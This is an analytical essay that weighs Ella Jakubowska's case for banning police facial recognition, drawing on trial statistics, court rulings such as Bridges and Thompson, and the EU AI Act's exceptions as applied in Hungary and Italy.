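A low false alert rate does not guarantee useful alerts, because that also depends on whether anyone on the watchlist walks past. British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at London stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June 2026, after more than 330,000 scans, the trial had produced no correct alerts and one false one. One error in that many scans is an excellent rate, but it was also the system's only alert. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results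 from rail trial* (2026) reports that by the end of September the force had scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with no arrests resulting directly from the technology.

Sussex Police have described their system as "100 percent" accurate. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that it scanned 180,000 faces and sent 61 alerts, all of them correct. These figures don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. They also don't answer Jakubowska, who objects to scanning the other 179,939 faces at all.

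### Eight of the Met's ten false alerts

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the period its latest annual report covers, the Met scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after deployments, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The system produced ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people concerned and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. For all of 2025, the South East Londoner reports over 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts. If those 12 were 0.56% of all alerts, the total was a little over 2,100.

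Eight of the ten people in the annual report were Black. The Met said that this was based on "a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on who walked past the cameras. Chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in 18 if half of those people were Black, and about one time in 2,400 if a quarter were. In the 2021 census, no London borough was more than about 27% Black, although the people passing a camera van may differ from the residents.

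The small sample is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the imbalance, but this doesn't prove that the algorithm is biased. The calculation assumes that the ten alerts were independent, and a watchlist with a high proportion of Black people could produce the same pattern. Publishing the ethnic make-up of watchlists and crowds would help show whether the algorithm is biased.

The absolute risk is very low whatever the explanation. Eight false alerts among three million scans is a much smaller problem than the 2020 paper's phrase "traumatic repeated false identifications" suggests. A false alert can still frighten the person stopped. Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's cameras wrongly identified as a suspect in February 2024, told the BBC that the stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive".

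### Mr H and the list of 200

Mistakes can do far more harm when police search a database after a crime, because a match may lead to a charge and not just a brief conversation. In 2023 Jakubowska, with Hajira Maryam and Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International, told the story of a Frenchman they call Mr H in *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight*.

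After a burglary at a logistics company in 2019, French police compared security footage with a government database of eight million faces. The system listed 200 people as possible suspects. The police picked out Mr H and charged him, although no physical evidence connected him to the crime. At the trial his lawyer asked how the system had compiled the list, and the court refused to have the information shared. The court sentenced Mr H to 18 months in prison.

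Grother's presentation helps explain why the lawyer's question mattered. Some searches return only the faces that score above a threshold. Others return a fixed number of the closest faces and leave an investigator to choose. A place on this second kind of list is very weak evidence, because the search fills every place, even the 150th, however poor the likeness. To test the case against Mr H, the defence needed to know what kind of search it was, where he ranked and how good the footage was.

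A better algorithm would have made a burglar who was in the database more likely to appear near the top of the results, but it would not have given the defence any information about the search. Mr H's case is better seen as evidence of an unfair trial. It does not show racial bias, although Jakubowska and colleagues call the technology "notoriously discriminatory", and they do not show that he was innocent. A court could have made the trial fair by ordering disclosure, or by refusing to convict on a match without independent evidence, while leaving the police free to run such searches.

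Wrongful arrests in the United States fit the argument from bias more closely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases by March 2026, most involving people who were not white. But it also describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail because of a false match. As police run more searches, even a system with no racial bias will produce more cases like hers.

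### Equal accuracy and unequal deployment

Facial recognition software can make more mistakes with some groups than with others (unequal error), and police can use it on some groups more than others (unequal deployment). Better software cannot fix unequal deployment. Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size and have equal numbers of wanted people, but police send a facial recognition van to one of them four times as often. Even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, people in that neighbourhood will be scanned four times as often and get four times as many false alerts, and wanted people there will be far more likely to be caught.

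Jakubowska's case about discrimination is most durable where it concerns how authorities use the technology. Jakubowska and Naranjo call surveillance and profiling systems "sorting technologies", which authorities use to decide who is risky and to treat people differently as a result. They expect the burden to fall on migrants, poor communities and people of colour, whom the authorities already watch most. In her own opinion article, Jakubowska points to what has happened in the past when societies have divided over who is "constructed as suspicious, abnormal and aberrant".

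In their 2023 article, Jakubowska and colleagues cite Amnesty's finding that people in areas of New York with more racist stop-and-search policing are also likely to be more exposed to facial recognition. They also describe Dwreck Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser whom police identified with facial recognition after a protest and then harassed at his apartment for four hours without a warrant. Police had identified the right man, so a more accurate system would not have helped him.

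Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, warned in a February 2026 report that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, 2026). The police can reply that they put cameras where the crime is. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the Met chose Croydon for its fixed cameras because of high crime rates and earlier deployments there, and that more than 60% of the people arrested had offended in Croydon. Residents of such places are often the victims of those crimes, and many may want the cameras.

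That is a good reason for an uneven map, but it doesn't show that the watchlists are fair. Essex Police compile their watchlists from crime data and intelligence, and don't normally record the lists' ethnic make-up. If officers in the past arrested one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a list built from their records would reflect that difference. The force found no disparity in what happened after an alert, but that finding doesn't show whether the right people were on the list.

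Police could deal with some of this by publishing the composition of watchlists, restricting them to serious offences and justifying each camera location. Spreading the cameras evenly would be the simplest way to end unequal deployment, but it would subject many more people to scanning, which Jakubowska would consider worse.

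## Why does Jakubowska reject safeguards and exceptions in favour of a ban?

Defenders of facial recognition usually respond to critics by offering more safeguards, such as restricting watchlists to serious offences or justifying each camera's location. Jakubowska wants a ban instead, for four reasons. No safeguard can make a violation of rights acceptable. The law already bans some products that nobody can make safe. Regulators cannot keep up if they have to stop unlawful uses one at a time. And allowing any exception means installing the cameras and software that later uses need.

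### Rights, asbestos and the endless treadmill

The claim that nobody can safeguard a violation depends on the argument about the essence of rights. But the 2023 article also makes the practical point that safeguards can do little "to stop people having to look over their shoulder everywhere they go". This is true of rules about who may go on a watchlist, which do not reassure passers-by who have never heard of them or do not trust the police to follow them. It is less true of limits on time and place, because people who know that the police scan only a few announced streets on a few days need not look over their shoulders elsewhere.

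In the 2021 essay for about:intel, Jakubowska compares RBI with dangerous substances. Some medicines are safe on prescription, and farmers may use some pesticides under strict controls. But the EU does not permit certain asbestos compounds, or thalidomide for morning sickness, because no conditions would make them safe enough. Jakubowska argues that RBI in public spaces belongs with these banned substances.

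The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that banning a technology is extreme in itself, but it does not show that RBI belongs with asbestos. Lawmakers had evidence that asbestos kills people, whereas the evidence that scanning deters people from lawful acts is thin. Thalidomide also complicates the argument, since doctors still prescribe it for a blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy. The law forbids one use of the drug, much as Jakubowska would forbid one use of biometrics but allow phone unlocking. A government could distinguish further between uses, treating an hour's search for a kidnapped child differently from a camera that runs all year.

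Jakubowska's complaint about regulators does not depend on a theory of rights. She describes campaigners and data protection authorities as being on an "endless treadmill", where they stop a French school, the Italian police or a Dutch supermarket and "countless more pop up in their place". A test of necessity and proportionality requires somebody to examine each system, often after it has started scanning. If biometric mass surveillance were banned, police and shops would know beforehand that they may not use it, and a complainant would only have to show that they had. But the same overstretched authorities would have to enforce the ban, and the GDPR's existing prohibition has not prevented the abuses she complains about.

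A further weakness of case-by-case enforcement is that a regulator's reasons for blocking a system can amount to a list of what the government must fix to bring it back. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority blocked SARI Real Time, a live facial recognition system that the police wanted to use. According to Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*, the authority asked the interior ministry for an adequate legal basis, including criteria for the watchlist and rules on false positives.

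### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act gave Jakubowska a chance to replace this piecemeal enforcement with a ban. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a position that Jakubowska thought weakened the Commission's already limited draft. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public spaces. By November its negotiators were considering exceptions, and the final deal included them. In Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*, Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the Parliament, blamed the Council for weakening the bans.

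Article 5(1)(h) of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids the police to use real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
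- finding or identifying a person suspected of an offence on a set list, which includes murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) explains the conditions. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, though in urgent cases they may start first and apply within 24 hours. The exceptions have no effect until a member state passes a law adopting them. That law may be narrower than the Act but not wider, so a state can allow only searches for missing people, or keep the full ban.

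The rules for retrospective RBI are lighter. The Act classes it as high-risk rather than prohibited, and requires authorisation and a targeted search, but does not limit police to the list of serious crimes. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation has moved the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT firm noze. The rules on retrospective RBI should therefore start then too.

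Jakubowska wrote in EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (May 2024) that the EU's AI Act took "a potentially dystopian step towards legalising live public facial recognition", which no EU country had explicitly allowed before. But she said the Act also accepted that lawmakers must ban AI systems that are incompatible with a democratic society, a principle that industry had fought. She hoped other countries would follow that principle.

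"Towards" is accurate, because the Act does not authorise police to scan anyone. EDRi's own guide says that live police use is always illegal without a national law, which is clearer than the Law Enforcement Directive had been. The Act made the default stricter but also gave governments a template for making exceptions. Whether this was a gain for Jakubowska depends on how many governments use the template.

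The guide tries to keep that number low by reading the exceptions narrowly. Some of its readings are persuasive, such as the argument that a specific threat is limited in time and place and so can hardly justify permanent cameras across a city. But EDRi also suggests complaining about any search for a suspect that scans innocent people. Every live search does this, so the exceptions would permit nothing, and a court is unlikely to conclude that lawmakers wrote them that way.

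The national security exemption is broader than any of the three exceptions because a system used for national security falls outside the Act, so none of the conditions apply. Jakubowska told Computer Weekly that this "get-out-of-jail-free card" would let governments and firms disregard the whole Act.

### Does one exception lead to others?

Jakubowska uses the image of a hole in a bucket to predict function creep by governments, meaning the spread of a system or its data beyond the purpose that justified it. The prediction is plausible because the first use takes the most money and effort. A government has to buy cameras and software, train officers and persuade the public, but adding another offence later may take only an amendment. In the 2023 article, Jakubowska warned that the infrastructure would be "ready and waiting for us at the press of a button", and that if the Act permitted exceptions,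 campaigners would soon be fighting surveillance laws in all 27 member states.

The article's evidence came from Serbia, which is not in the EU. Jakubowska wrote that its government had twice used the draft Act's exceptions to try to legalise thousands of Huawei cameras with facial recognition. The exceptions may have supplied the wording, but they did not start the project. about:intel's *Automated Video-Surveillance* lists an October 2020 essay on mass surveillance in Belgrade by Bojan Perkov of the SHARE Foundation, published six months before the Commission's draft. Jakubowska's account also implies that neither attempt had succeeded. Serbia is better evidence that a government will borrow respectable language to justify surveillance than that an exception makes it want surveillance.

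Hungary is a much stronger case. On 18 March 2025 its parliament banned gatherings that display or promote homosexuality and authorised facial recognition to monitor people who attended them, according to Liberties, a civil liberties network. A constitutional amendment followed on 14 April. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a legal organisation that supports civil society groups, says parliament rushed the changes through without public debate and greatly widened the technology's use at events. The offence was attending a peaceful march that the police had banned, which is far less serious than terrorism or kidnapping.

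Budapest Pride still went ahead in June 2025. ECNL puts attendance at 200,000 to 300,000, and the organisers estimated more than 350,000, the most in the event's history. The threat of being identified did not prevent a large turnout, but many people may have come because of the ban, and attendance figures do not show who stayed at home. In January 2026, the authorities charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, over his part in the march. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary new government needs to restore rule of law* (2026) called on the authorities to drop the case and on parliament to amend the assembly law.

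Voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026, and police authorised that year's Budapest Pride march. But PBS's *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride* reported that the new government had not repealed the legislation against the march. A less tolerant government could use that legislation again, which is the danger Jakubowska describes.

Hungary shows how quickly a government can widen a power, but the AI Act's narrow exceptions did not cause it to do so. None of them covers a peaceful march, and EDRi's guide says that live monitoring of a demonstration would be illegal under both the Act and the directive. Hungary's parliament could have repealed a national ban just as easily. An EU-wide ban would be harder to remove, since no single government could change it, but a government willing to defy the twenty other member states that signed a petition against the Pride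 law might have ignored it.

In Italy the exceptions became national law. On 4 August 2026, five years after the regulator blocked SARI Real Time, the cabinet gave final approval to a decree on police use of AI. For preventive use, a public prosecutor can authorise live identification in a defined area for up to fifteen days, and can renew the authorisation. According to noze, investigations have a separate procedure that goes through a judge, but *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes a double check by prosecutor and judge. McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy was deploying the technology by October.

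This is what Jakubowska predicted for every member state, but the decree was narrowed before it was approved. Eunews (2026) reported doubts about whether an earlier version was compatible with EU law. That version provided for automatic biometric processing of everyone in a venue, so that police could search the footage later. The data protection authority objected in July that the Act allows only targeted searches. noze reports that in the final version, cameras record without processing anyone's face, recognition begins only after a confirmed offence, and the police delete the images after seven days unless an investigation is open. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) also says the main change concerned the collection of biometric data in public places.

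A regulator therefore used the Act's limits to stop indiscriminate processing before it began. The power to renew is more worrying. It is too early to know whether prosecutors will renew routinely, but if they do, a fifteen-day measure could become the near-permanent use that Jakubowska expects.

In Britain, the equipment itself has spread. Police began with vans, which they can drive away, and the Met has since installed fixed cameras in Croydon. Page (2026) reports in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the official who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras thinks live facial recognition is entering the ordinary CCTV network. Fixed cameras fit Jakubowska's prediction better than vans do, because a later government would only have to change what they are set to detect.

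### The case for safeguards

The strongest argument against a total ban comes from emergencies. Suppose a man has abducted a child, the police have a good photograph of the child, and they believe the two are heading for one of three railway stations. Under Jakubowska's ban, the police could not run live facial recognition at those stations even for an hour, with a judge's permission and every other face deleted immediately. The child's parents would have to accept a serious risk to spare each commuter an intrusion lasting a fraction of a second.

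Governments also make this case for terrorism and wanted suspects. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition what does the majority want to do* reports that the Italian decree covers cases ranging from terrorism to missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, said there was "no generalised Big Brother". Democracies also let police search homes and listen to phone calls, which can be far more intrusive than a scan. They control these powers with warrants, inspections and courts rather than abolishing them when some officers abuse them.

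Jakubowska replies that a phone tap starts with a suspect, whereas a live search has to scan everyone else. Jakubowska also doubts that "a risky and unreliable technology" would help in an urgent situation at all, and complained in 2023 that the surveillance industry asked lawmakers to take its effectiveness on trust. That doubt is weaker now that the Met makes hundreds of arrests a year after deployments, which shows that the cameras can find wanted people. But the arrests do not show how often cameras would find an abducted child in time, and a government that relies on such cases ought to produce that evidence.

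FRA, the EU's rights agency, takes the emergency seriously but would still restrict what police can do. Its 2019 conditions, as summarised in Biometric Update's *EU rights agency urges authorities to seriously consider biometric facial identification risks*, include a clear and detailed law and an assessment of necessity and proportionality that considers the purpose, the place and the margin of error. FRA's *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes* describes a later project to work out what safeguards police would need. The resulting report appeared on 30 September 2026. According to FRA's *Data protection, privacy and new technologies*, it draws on interviews, a public survey and observation of police at work, and finds that remote biometric identification can protect people from crime but poses serious risks to their rights. Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los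 Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles* reports that it covers seven countries and calls for controls before any system goes into operation.

Remote biometric identification (RBI) is already biometric mass surveillance by Jakubowska's definition, however carefully it is controlled. Some other critics of the technology leave room for control. Kuskonmaz, Plájás and colleagues write in *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states*, a study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, that RBI could become biometric mass surveillance "if left unchecked".

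### What British judges asked of the police

In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whom the force had scanned with live facial recognition in Cardiff, won in the Court of Appeal. The judges found that the force's rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. They also faulted its data protection assessment and its failure to check the software for bias. Better rules and more testing could fix all of these faults.

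Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the cameras' effect on him negligible, and said that the same effect on many other people did not give it more weight. This weakens Jakubowska's case, which relies on the number of innocent people scanned. The best reply is that the harm is collective. A city where nobody can be anonymous may be worse for protest and journalism even if each scan barely affects the person scanned. This reply applies better to a large network than to the two deployments in Cardiff.

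Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch brought the second case against the Met, which had wrongly stopped Thompson after its cameras matched him to a photograph of his brother. The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of the ruling, explains that the Met's 2024 policy limits deployments to hotspots for crime or missing people, security operations, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including its possible chilling effect on protest. The judges held that these rules fixed the defects found in *Bridges*.

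The ruling was narrow, although one reaction quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* called it a "significant and important victory for public safety". The claimants did not argue that the technology was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges considered only whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the question speculation. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

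Clear rules can also permit extensive scanning. Page explains that the Met divides London into hexagons and treats those with crime rates in the top 25% for each command unit as hotspots. About a quarter of each unit's hexagons will therefore qualify, however far crime falls. The policy sets out where officers may scan, which satisfied the judges, but does little to limit how much of the city they may cover. This supports Jakubowska's suspicion of safeguards, though a stricter policy could cap the number of deployments.

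Neither British case tested the claim about the essence of rights. British courts apply the European Convention on Human Rights, not the EU Charter, and the Convention has no equivalent of the Charter's Article 52(1).

EU data protection authorities have given Jakubowska more support. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people's faces, gait or other features in publicly accessible spaces. These bodies supervise the safeguards, so their doubts about relying on safeguards carry weight. But they were advising on a draft law, and lawmakers chose exceptions instead.

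Judges and regulators have since mostly pressed for strict conditions. In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU held that police may collect biometric data only where strictly necessary, and objected to "indiscriminate and generalised collection" (Eunews, 2026). It also accepted penalties for refusing to give data when collection is strictly necessary, though a passer-by who does not know about a camera can hardly refuse. Biometric Update's *Europol report highlights FRT’s role in policing as civil rights concerns intensify* quotes a joint statement on facial recognition that Germany's data protection authorities issued in September 2024. They called it a serious threat to fundamental rights, but their chairman, Alexander Roßnagel, asked for a specific legal basis for such measures. A parliament can meet that demand by passing a law, and Italy's government met a similar demand from its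 own regulator by issuing a decree.
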